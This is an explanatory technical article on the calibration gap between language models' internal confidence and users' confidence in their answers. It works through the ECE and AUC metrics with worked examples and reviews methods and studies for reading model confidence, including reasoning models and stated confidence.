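# The calibration gap between language models' internal confidence and users' confidence in their answers

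## Two estimates of whether an answer is right, and how each is scored

A language model computes probabilities as it writes, and these carry some information about whether its answer is right. The reader sees only the words and has to judge from them. The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches the accuracy of its answers and how closely the reader's confidence does. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this gap in experiments with 301 people and three models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025).

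In their toy example of the method, a researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question with four options, A to D, and reads off the probability the model assigns to each. C gets the highest, 0.46. The researcher then prompts the model again for an explanation of the answer C, and shows a person the question and the explanation but not the 0.46. The person puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95. The correct answer is A. The model's probability for C was above the 0.25 expected from a blind guess but still below even odds, while the person was almost certain that C was right.

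In the experiments, people who read a model's default explanation, written without instructions on how confident to sound, overestimated how often the answers were right. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Both problems were smaller among explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence.

An answer is either right or wrong, so one answer can't show whether a confidence of 0.46 was accurate. Confidence has to be scored over many answers, and there is more than one way to do this.

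### What the model computes and what the reader sees

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, called the token probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A chat window shows the chosen tokens, but it does not normally show their probabilities or which other tokens were nearly as probable.

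Model confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer is right, which researchers compute from the model's token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, they can simply compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer belongs. Users normally don't see this estimate.

Human confidence is a reader's estimate of the probability that the model's answer is right. The reader sees only the model's text but also draws on what they know about the subject. For their multiple-choice experiments, Steyvers and colleagues used questions on which people without special training do little better than chance, and they expected the explanation to matter more than the reader's own knowledge.

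Stated confidence is the confidence that a model puts into its output, as a number ("I'm 70% sure") or in words ("I'm not sure"). Because it is part of the text, readers can see it and take it into account. They can't do this with model confidence unless someone makes the text reflect it. In a second toy example, about a trivia question, the Irvine team did so by prompting the model, whose confidence was 0.18, to write an explanation that sounded unsure.

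Some studies find that language models recognise the limits of their knowledge, and others find that they do not. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) attributes part of this conflict to differences in method and in how studies use the word "confidence". It divides the methods into implicit ones, where an outside observer infers confidence from token probabilities or from how consistently the model answers, and explicit ones, where the model states its confidence in words. It also reports that confidence from token probabilities follows accuracy more closely, question by question, than stated confidence does. A model's token probabilities can therefore be fairly informative while the stated confidence that users read is much less so.

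### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Among answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. In *How to measure metacognition*, a review for psychologists, Fleming and Lau (2014) give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if the forecasts of rain average 60% over the year and it rains on 60% of days.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 60% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

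The standard score for calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example everything between 0.8 and 0.9 in one bin. Within each bin the researcher takes the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and finds the distance between the two. The ECE is the average of those distances, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

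$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. A score of zero is perfect.

For discrimination the usual score is the area under the curve, or AUC. Pair every right answer with every wrong answer. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, 0 if it has the lower, and one half if the two are equal. The AUC is the average over all pairs:

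$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{pos}}\,N_{\mathrm{neg}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathrm{pos}}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\mathrm{neg}}}s(C_i,C_j),\qquad s=\begin{cases}1 & C_i>C_j\\ \tfrac12 & C_i=C_j\\ 0 & C_i<C_j\end{cases}$$

$N_{\mathrm{pos}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{neg}}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ is the confidence in right answer $i$, and $C_j$ is the confidence in wrong answer $j$. The AUC is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so subtracting ten points from every estimate leaves it unchanged.

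Both gaps compare human and model confidence on the same answers. The calibration gap is the ECE of human confidence minus the ECE of model confidence. The discrimination gap is the AUC of model confidence minus the AUC of human confidence. The order is reversed because lower values are better for ECE, unlike AUC, so a positive gap always means that human confidence scored worse than model confidence.

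### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. Its confidence is 0.8 for five of the answers and 0.2 for the other five. A user reads all ten answers and gives each a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.7.

| Who and how confident | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Model, 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| User, 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
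| User, 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |

With one bin per confidence level, the model's confidence equals the accuracy in both bins, so its ECE is 0. The user's confidence is 0.9 in the first bin, where accuracy is 0.6, and 0.7 in the second, where accuracy is 0.4. Both gaps are 0.3, so the user's ECE is 0.30.

The AUC is computed over the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A pair scores one point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. The model has 16 pairs in the correct order, with the right answer at 0.8 and the wrong one at 0.2, one pair in the wrong order and eight ties. That gives 16 + 4 = 20 points out of 25, an AUC of 0.80. The user has nine pairs in the correct order, four in the wrong order and twelve ties, which gives 9 + 6 = 15 points and an AUC of 0.60. On these ten answers the calibration gap is 0.30 and the discrimination gap is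 0.20.

The "curve" in the name is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it gives the same results. Each point on the curve represents a cut-off, with every answer at or above the cut-off treated as trusted. The point's height is the share of right answers that pass, and its distance across is the share of wrong answers that pass. A cut-off of 0.8 on the model's figures lets through four of the five right answers and one of the five wrong ones, which gives a point at 0.2 across and 0.8 up. The area under the straight lines joining this point to the bottom-left and top-right corners is 0.80. Using straight lines is equivalent to counting ties as half a point.

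Neither score can stand in for the other. Consider someone who answers "50%" to all ten questions. There is one bin, with confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.5, so the ECE is 0, as good as the model's. All 25 pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.5, the value for pure guessing. By calibration alone this person would count as an ideal judge of the model, while having no idea which five answers to distrust. (The perfect ECE also depends on luck. Had the model got seven right, the same shrug would have scored 0.2.)

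Fleming and Lau give a contrived case that fails in the opposite way. A woman taking a general-knowledge test gets 60% of the questions right. She rates each of her correct answers as 90% likely to be right and each of her errors as 80% likely. Because she rates every right answer above every wrong one, her AUC is 1. Her ECE is 0.38, worse than that of the user above, mostly because she rates her wrong answers as 80% likely to be right.

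The two failures call for different remedies. Anyone who knew the woman's habits could read her "80%" as "wrong" and tell her right answers from her wrong ones without error. Relabelling also fixes the user's calibration in the ten-answer example, where replacing each 0.9 with 0.6 and each 0.7 with 0.4 lowers the ECE to 0. But the AUC stays at 0.60, because relabelling doesn't change how the answers are ranked. A general warning to trust chatbots less could at best have the same effect. It might lower people's average estimate to the right level, but they still wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

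### What the calibration error leaves out

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A much more timid reader might give 0.3 to the five answers that the user rated 0.9, and 0.1 to the five that the user rated 0.7. The accuracies in the two bins are still 0.6 and 0.4, so both differences are still 0.3. The timid reader has the same ECE (0.30) and AUC (0.60) as the user, even though the user trusts the model far too much and the timid reader trusts it far too little.

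To tell the two apart, Steyvers and colleagues also report the overconfidence error, which counts a bin only when confidence exceeds accuracy. The measure comes from Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, a study of a training method for neural networks, mostly image classifiers. They wanted a score for settings where a confident mistake does the most harm:

$$\mathrm{OE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\Bigl[\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\times\max\bigl(0,\;\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

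The timid reader scores 0. The user scores 0.24 rather than 0.30 because the formula multiplies each overshoot by the bin's confidence, so an overshoot of 0.3 counts as 0.27 in the 0.9 bin and 0.21 in the 0.7 bin. The overconfidence error is therefore not the same as the overconfident part of the ECE, and subtracting it from the ECE does not give the amount of underconfidence.

ECE also depends on the width of the bins, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose five answers have a confidence of 0.8 and one of them is right, while another five have a confidence of 0.2 and four of them are right. With a bin for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.6. With all ten answers in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0. Real studies use much narrower bins, but some error can still cancel inside them. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge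 that ECE can underestimate the true calibration error, but argue that this should not be a significant issue when comparing two ECEs. That is reasonable if binning hides about as much error in people's confidence as in the model's. It might not, because people tend to answer in round numbers, while a model's probabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Errors can also cancel out between people. Each participant in the Irvine experiments rated 40 answers, too few to fill the bins, so the team computed the human ECE for the whole group. This can make individuals look better calibrated than they are. If one reader gives 70% to ten answers and five are right, and another gives 70% to ten answers and nine are right, each has an ECE of 0.2. Together they have fourteen right out of twenty answers at 70%, so their pooled ECE is 0. The pooled figure measures whether answers rated 70% across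 the group are right 70% of the time, not whether each participant is well calibrated. The human AUC does not have this problem, because the researchers computed it for each participant separately and averaged the results.

### Two ambiguities in the published definitions

Steyvers and colleagues describe the calibration gap in two ways. In their abstract, it is the difference between human confidence in the answers and the models' actual confidence. Read literally, that means subtracting one confidence from the other, or 0.95 minus 0.46 in the toy example. In the body of the paper, they define it as a difference in the reliability of the two, and they plot and discuss the difference between two ECEs, each of which measures how far confidence is from accuracy.

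In the ten-answer example, the two measures of the gap agree. The user's average confidence is 0.8 and the model's is 0.5, so the difference in confidence is 0.30, the same as the difference in ECE. They match because the model is perfectly calibrated and the user is overconfident in every bin. In other cases the two measures can differ. Suppose a model has 0.9 confidence in each of ten answers, seven of them right, and a reader has 0.5 confidence in each. Human minus model confidence is −0.4, but the difference in ECE is 0 because both are 0.2 away from the true accuracy, in opposite directions. The experiments include a real case of a miscalibrated model. On short trivia questions, the confidence of one of the models, GPT-4o, was somewhat too low, so a reader who matched it would also have been underconfident.

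A third reading appears in the earlier preprint by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*. The preprint already defines the gap in terms of reliability, but then glosses it as the gap between the model's confidence and people's perception of that confidence. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers described it as a disconnect between what the models know and what people think they know. But participants estimated whether the answer was right, not how confident the model was. Someone who thought "it sounds certain, but it's probably mistaken" would perceive the model's tone accurately and still have low human confidence in the answer. The difference in ECE fits what the researchers measured, so "calibration gap" has that meaning from here on.

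"Reliability" is not much help as a substitute. Calibration plots are often called reliability diagrams, but Fleming and Lau list "reliability" as a synonym for discrimination.

The second ambiguity is about ties in the AUC. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives a pair 1 point if the right answer has strictly higher confidence and 0 otherwise, so a tie earns nothing. The usual definition gives half a point. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, a statistics paper from 2019, has the standard formula with ties resolved at random, and *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) likewise counts them as half. On the ten answers the choice makes a large difference:

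| Who | AUC, ties worth half | AUC, ties worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| User (0.9 and 0.7) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Someone who always gives 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

In a real experiment, ignoring ties would lower almost only the human scores, because people give round numbers, while model confidence has many decimal places and two answers seldom share a value. Suppose a participant uses only the six values from 50% to 100% in steps of ten, equally often, with no idea which answers are right. About one pair in six would be a tie. With half credit for ties, this participant would score 0.5 on average, as someone who is guessing should, but the printed formula would give about 0.42. If the published human AUCs, which are close to 0.6 against about 0.75 for the models, left out ties in this way, the correct human figures would be higher by something like 0.08, and roughly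 half of the discrimination gap would be due to the omission.

The code probably gives tied ratings half credit, and the printed formula is most likely a simplified version of it. The paper describes an AUC of 0.5 as no better than chance, which is true of tied ratings only with half credit, and standard statistical software gives half credit by default. The data and analysis code are in a public repository on the Open Science Framework, so readers can check.

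### Where the measures come from

None of these scores was new when researchers applied them to language models. The oldest strand is forecasting. In 1950 Brier proposed scoring a probability forecast by its squared distance from what happened, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, and averaging over forecasts. A lower score is better. As Fleming and Lau explain, Murphy later showed that this average splits into parts:

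$$\text{Brier score}=O+C-R$$

$O$ depends only on how often the event happens. $C$, the calibration term, is the average squared difference between each category's confidence and its accuracy. $R$, the resolution, measures how widely the categories' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and is related to the AUC. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how people make decisions with AI advice, treats "resolution" and "discrimination" as forecasters' two names for the same quality.

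For the ten answers, $O$ is 0.25 for everybody, because half the answers are right. The model has $C=0$ and $R=0.09$, for a score of 0.16. The user has $C=0.09$ and $R=0.01$, for a score of 0.33. The person who says 50% every time has zero for both and scores 0.25, which is better than the user's score, even though the user has at least a faint sense of which answers are right. The combined score hides this ability, but separate scores for calibration and discrimination show it.

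ECE comes from machine learning, where it is used to check whether a classifier's probabilities can be taken at face value. The interest in discrimination comes from the psychology of metacognition, which studies how people monitor their own thinking. Psychologists call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity and separate it from metacognitive bias, the general tendency to give high or low ratings. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* explains that they do so because people can decide to rate everything high or low, and a measure of ability should not change when they do. AUC meets that requirement as long as the order of the ratings stays the same. Psychologists call it the area under the type 2 ROC curve, where "type 2" means that the ratings concern whether a decision was correct, not the state of the world it was about.

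Steyvers and Peters treat ECE as a measure of metacognitive calibration and AUC as a measure of metacognitive sensitivity. They also repeat a warning from the psychological literature that most measures of sensitivity, including AUC, depend partly on how well the subject does the task. A person or model can therefore appear to get better at judging its answers merely by getting more of them right. The calibration-gap experiments largely avoid this problem because model and human confidence refer to the same answers, so accuracy is the same for both. The problem remains in comparisons between models, whose accuracy can differ.

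The borrowing is imperfect because metacognition is about judging one's own answers. Model confidence fits loosely, since it comes from the same network that produced the answer. Human confidence in these experiments does not fit, because the reader is judging the model's answer from a short piece of prose. Steyvers and Peters point out that people have a kind of access to their own thoughts that they lack to anyone else's. Readers also have no access to the model's probabilities. Some discrimination gap is therefore to be expected when readers know little about the subject. Readers who know a lot could reverse the gap, because a chemist, for example, can spot a wrong formula in an answer to which the model assigns a confidence of 0.99.

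## Reading a confidence figure from the model

Researchers can ask readers how confident they are in an answer, but they need a procedure to measure the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used one procedure for multiple-choice questions and another for short answers. Both work best on models that answer immediately, and most problems with them in 2026 come from models that reason before answering.

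### Multiple choice: the probabilities of four letters

After a question with four options, the next token ought to be a letter. The developer's programming interface (API) can return the most probable next tokens with their log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. The Irvine team requested the top five. Suppose these come back:

| Next token | Log-probability | Probability | Share among the letters |
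|---|---|---|---|
| C | −0.92 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A | −1.43 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| B | −2.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| The | −2.30 | 0.10 | |
| D | −3.22 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.80. The remaining 0.20 belongs to tokens that are not options, such as "The", which would start a sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.80 makes the four sum to one. The model's answer is C, with a model confidence of 0.50.

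Without the division it would be 0.40, and papers report calibration errors computed both ways under the same name. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two versions for five small open models on five benchmarks, with five prompt wordings each. The expected calibration error differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme of the 125 combinations, it was 0.891 without the division and 0.066 with it.

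The division also means that confidence can't fall below 0.25, because the largest of four shares is always at least that. A model that gives all four options equal probability therefore gets a confidence of 0.25, not 0. Sometimes the procedure yields no figure. The Irvine team had to drop 8.7% of GPT-3.5's answers because the returned tokens did not include the letters they needed.

### Short answers: asking whether the answer is true

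A trivia question has no list of options, so one could use the probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence figure. But the same answer can take several forms ("JFK", "Kennedy", "John F. Kennedy"), and the model's probability is spread over all of them. A low probability for one form doesn't necessarily mean that the model is likely to be wrong.

The P(True) method, from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, avoids this problem. The model first answers the question. A second prompt repeats the question with the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. The researcher reads the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" and divides the probability of "True" by their sum, as with the letters.

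Suppose the question is which planet the moon Miranda orbits, and the model answers "Neptune". In reply to the second prompt, "True" has a log-probability of −1.71, which is a probability of 0.18, and "False" has a log-probability of −0.33, which is a probability of 0.72. P(True) is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72) = 0.20. This is suitably low, because Miranda orbits Uranus. P(True) can fall below 0.25, and a model can rate an answer it has just produced as probably false.

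Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were in the right format, and that P(True) gave encouraging results across a range of tasks. Those results improved when the model saw many of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. The Irvine team used a simpler version, in which GPT-4o mini (called GPT-4o in their paper) judged a single answer. They put ten example questions with answers before each new question to keep the replies short, and half of the replies were two words or fewer.

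### How good the figures were

Before choosing questions for their participants, the Irvine researchers computed model confidence on two much larger sets: the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from high-school to professional level, and 5,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA.

| Model (2022–2024) | Questions | Method | Accuracy | AUC of model confidence |
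|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU, 14,042 | Letters | 63% | 0.78 |
| PaLM 2 | MMLU, 14,042 | Letters | 51% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | TriviaQA, 5,000 | P(True) | 85% | 0.85 |

These results come from older models, several generations behind those of late 2026. Even so, PaLM 2's confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 73% of pairs, though the model got barely half of its questions right. GPT-4o mini's higher figure comes from different questions and a different method, so it doesn't show that P(True) is the better method.

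The figures also depend on the prompt and the mix of questions. Putting five worked examples before each question raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% to 71%. The experiments with people used questions drawn roughly evenly across the range of model confidence, so they included a far larger share of low-confidence answers than the full question sets. On that selection, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 63% and its AUC was 0.78.

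### When the model reasons before it answers

Current models often write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When they do, the probability of the first token doesn't measure confidence in the final answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee show how the same mistake distorts accuracy scores. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam with four options, their five models got between 71% and 90% of the questions right when they answered directly. When the prompt asked for reasoning, a scorer that read only the first character gave them 10% to 20%, mostly below blind guessing, because the output began with words like "The" or "Let". Searching the same outputs for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss. Forcing a letter at the first position would avoid the mistake, but the probability would then measure confidence in the answer the model gives without reasoning, which may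 be different.

Trying to fix this by reading the letter's probability after the reasoning creates a worse problem, because the probability measures how well the answer fits the text before it. If the reasoning contains "therefore the answer should be C", C is almost certain to come next, whether or not it is right.

In an experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, a model reasoned and answered, then did both again with all the earlier text still in view. The answer's log-probability was clearly below zero in the first round and rose almost to zero in the second, which means a probability of almost 1, although the model had received no new information about the question. In ordinary single answers, too, the final answer tended to have a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned it more often, even when it was wrong.

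In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of five open models on mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 35% of the problems in GSMHard, a difficult set of word problems, and the confidence from its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.62. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, the ECE on each of three problem sets was equal to the share of problems it got wrong (0.042, 0.190 and 0.028), as it would be if the model's confidence were 1.00 in every answer.

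Averaging the probabilities of all the tokens, including the reasoning, gave better figures. Ma and colleagues found that this average tends to rise over the course of a correct solution and fall over a wrong one, through many small differences. For Llama on GSMHard, the plain average lowered the ECE from 0.62 to 0.46, and a geometric mean, which gives more weight to improbable steps, lowered it to 0.32, which is still very poor. The better results on easier sets may be partly luck, because the average may happen to be close to the accuracy there. On GSM8K, where Llama solved 82% of the problems, the plain average had an ECE of only 0.05. On GSMHard, where Llama solved 35%, the plain average had a mean of about 0.81 if it was too high throughout, which would mean it stayed near 0.8 on both sets and did not track accuracy very closely.

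Scores of this kind may mostly reflect the length of the answer. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested a popular score that averages token probability over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. She sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 maths problems from a small reasoning model and found that the score mostly measured solution length. Ranking solutions by length alone worked as well or better, and after accounting for length, the score carried no information about correctness. This result covers one model and one score, so it doesn't refute the whole-text averages. But Ma and colleagues suggest window-based scores as the natural next step, and those should first be compared with plain length.

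P(True) isn't reliably well calibrated either. On GSMHard, its ECE for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.33, roughly half that of the answer tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason, both had an ECE of 0.63.

Researchers who have questions with known answers can correct the model's confidence figures by fitting a curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy. Ma and colleagues got large improvements from as few as 50 such questions. But the curves do not transfer well to other datasets. One that they fitted to Llama's answers on GSMHard raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K by 0.19.

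### The same answer, read in two prompts

Even without reasoning, the probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect with five open models and four question sets. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Then they held the answer, its stated confidence and correctness fixed, and measured the answer's token probability in different prompts.

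| Measure, averaged over 20 model and question-set pairs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 |

A researcher will conclude that stated confidence is the better guide if they read the token probability after the bare question, but the worse one if they read it in the original prompt. The average token probability also moved from 0.15 to 0.73 for the same answers. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. This probably explains some of the disagreement among studies that compare the two kinds of confidence.

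The letter method is less exposed to this problem. When Kim and Kang's models chose from lettered options, the AUC ranking of the two kinds of confidence never reversed. Kim and Kang advise reading the probability in the prompt where the score will be used. The letter method does this automatically, because one reading supplies both the answer and the confidence. P(True) always needs a separate prompt, so the researcher has one more choice of wording to report.

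### Which models still show their probabilities

All of this requires access to the probabilities, which the strongest commercial models mostly no longer provide. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (June 2026), a benchmark, reports that OpenAI had withdrawn log-probabilities for its reasoning models, Google had switched them off for Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic had never offered them. Thirteen of the benchmark's methods need a model's internals, and the researchers could not run any of them on the three leading closed models.

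Access to log-probabilities increasingly depends on the model variant and how the provider serves it, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) still lists OpenAI's Responses API as able to return up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, but a particular model may not support this option. One group of researchers, discussed below, got no usable log-probabilities from DeepSeek, while another obtained them for a DeepSeek model through the hosting company Together.ai. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can read all of its log-probabilities.

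Researchers outside the companies cannot repeat the Irvine measurements on most of the leading closed models. They can still measure users' confidence, but they need a substitute for the model's internal confidence.

### Agreement among repeated answers

One substitute uses only the model's answers. The researcher asks the same question many times, with a sampling setting that lets the answers vary, and takes the share that match the most common answer as the confidence. If seven of ten answers to the Miranda question are "Uranus", the confidence is 0.7. This also suits reasoning models, because each answer comes with fresh reasoning and there is no single final token to rely on. It requires ten answers for every question, plus some way to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method also gives a confidence of 1 when the model makes the same mistake every time.

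Whether agreement beats the other substitutes depends on the case. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need no access to a model's internals, including sampling and stated confidence, across four models and four dataset settings. No method performed best in all of them.

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate model to estimate whether an answer is right. It reached an AUC of 0.86 on new answers from the seven language models in its training data, and it also generalised to 13 models outside that data. Its estimates could help people decide whether to trust an answer. But they are outside judgements of the text, more like a reader's estimate than the answering model's own probabilities, so comparing them with users' confidence would measure a different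 gap.

### Stated confidence

The easiest substitute for measuring a model's internal confidence is to ask the model for a number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a study with a preregistered analysis plan. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

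The average hides the hard-easy effect, a pattern familiar from research on people in which confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. On logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, where average accuracy was 59%, the models tended to be overconfident. On easy science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest were underconfident.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. They tell the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then ask it to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They take the actual probability from US life tables.

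| Margin allowed | Stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models that reason before answering did much better on this test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. They also gave round figures less often, with 61% of their values being multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, stated about 80% confidence on average when its guesses had a 53% chance of being right.

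Michael and colleagues had also planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities. They then noticed the problem with reading probabilities after step-by-step reasoning, and they had no usable probabilities from o3 or DeepSeek. They still reported the comparison for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probabilities were higher than the stated confidence and often slightly worse calibrated, as one would expect when they are read at the end of a chain of thought.

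Small models can be very overconfident on hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the five models Karmakar and Chatterjee tested answered between 16% and 29% of questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities for the same questions. On the easier benchmarks, stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated.

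The evidence on models from 2026 is thinner. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on matching three short handwritten answers to the ages and genders of their writers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and stated 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and stated 88%. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they defy stereotypes, so the study can't establish how often this happens. It does show that a newer model's stated confidence can be useless on a particular task, and that the more confident of two models can be the less accurate one.

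### What "internal confidence" can mean

The procedures above produce a number that a researcher computes, and it changes with the prompt, the normalisation and the token at which they read it. Phrases like "internal confidence" and "what the model knows" overstate this, because they suggest a belief that the model holds and fails to pass on. The number still has some role in the model's behaviour.

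The best evidence that language models use their confidence to guide their behavior comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the confidence in each answer, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 57% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% on the full set. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline far better than question difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence was about 77%.

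Prediction alone doesn't show that confidence drives the choice, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They compared its internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while it responded to new ones. At the strongest settings, the share of questions it declined ranged from 66.5% to 7%. This is causal evidence, but they had sorted the questions by how far the confidence in the best answer exceeded the confidence in declining. Pushing the model along that direction was almost certain to change how often it declined, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a signal that controls whether the model answers or declines than of a general sense of being right.

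The models' confidence can also be read in more than one way. Their stated confidence, elicited in a separate step, separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token figure did. Yet it helped predict which questions the models declined, even after accounting for the token figure. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, activity just before the answer carried information about each measure that the other lacked, so each appears to capture only part of a richer internal signal. Read directly, the same activity separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.59, so the richer signal was not knowledge of which answers were right.

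The raw figure also can't be read directly as the chance that an answer is correct. To calibrate GPT-4o's token probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the underlying scores by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities. With two options, that turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.75. Steyvers and colleagues used the probabilities without such a correction, which would easily remove some of the error they attribute to model confidence.

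Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, used a method from neuroscience to test whether the token figure reflects the strength of the evidence behind a choice. They showed models pairs of shapes or patches and varied how obvious the right choice was. If the figure reflects strength of evidence, it should rise on correct answers as the task gets easier but fall on wrong ones, because the evidence on an easy item can at most weakly favor the wrong choice. The figure followed this pattern in these simple visual tasks, and it also predicted which answers were right among items of equal difficulty. In complex visual reasoning it still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared. For a question about physics or history, then, a model confidence of 0.9 is useful for predicting whether the answer is right, but there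 is much less reason to treat it as a measure of the strength of the evidence behind the answer.

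## What users believed about the same answers

After measuring the model's confidence in each answer, Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the same answers, using readers of the models' default explanations in Experiment 1.

### How Experiment 1 worked

The researchers chose questions by model confidence, so that every participant would get both easy and hard ones. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, they took 35 questions from each of ten MMLU subjects, 350 per model, and spread them as evenly as they could over confidence levels from 0.2 to 1. Each model had its own set, because one model can have high confidence on a question where the other has low confidence. For GPT-4o mini, they took 336 of the 5,000 trivia questions, on topics such as geography, sports and politics, and spread them evenly over confidence levels from 0 to 1.

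Steyvers and colleagues then prompted each model for its default explanations. In one example from their preprint, the model had to pick which of four compounds has the wrong name. The right choice is "aluminum tribromide", which chemists call aluminum bromide. GPT-3.5 chose iron(III) nitrate and explained, with no hint of doubt, that the compound should be called iron(III) nitrate rather than iron(II) nitrate. The option already read "iron(III) nitrate", so a careful reader could have caught the mistake without knowing any chemistry.

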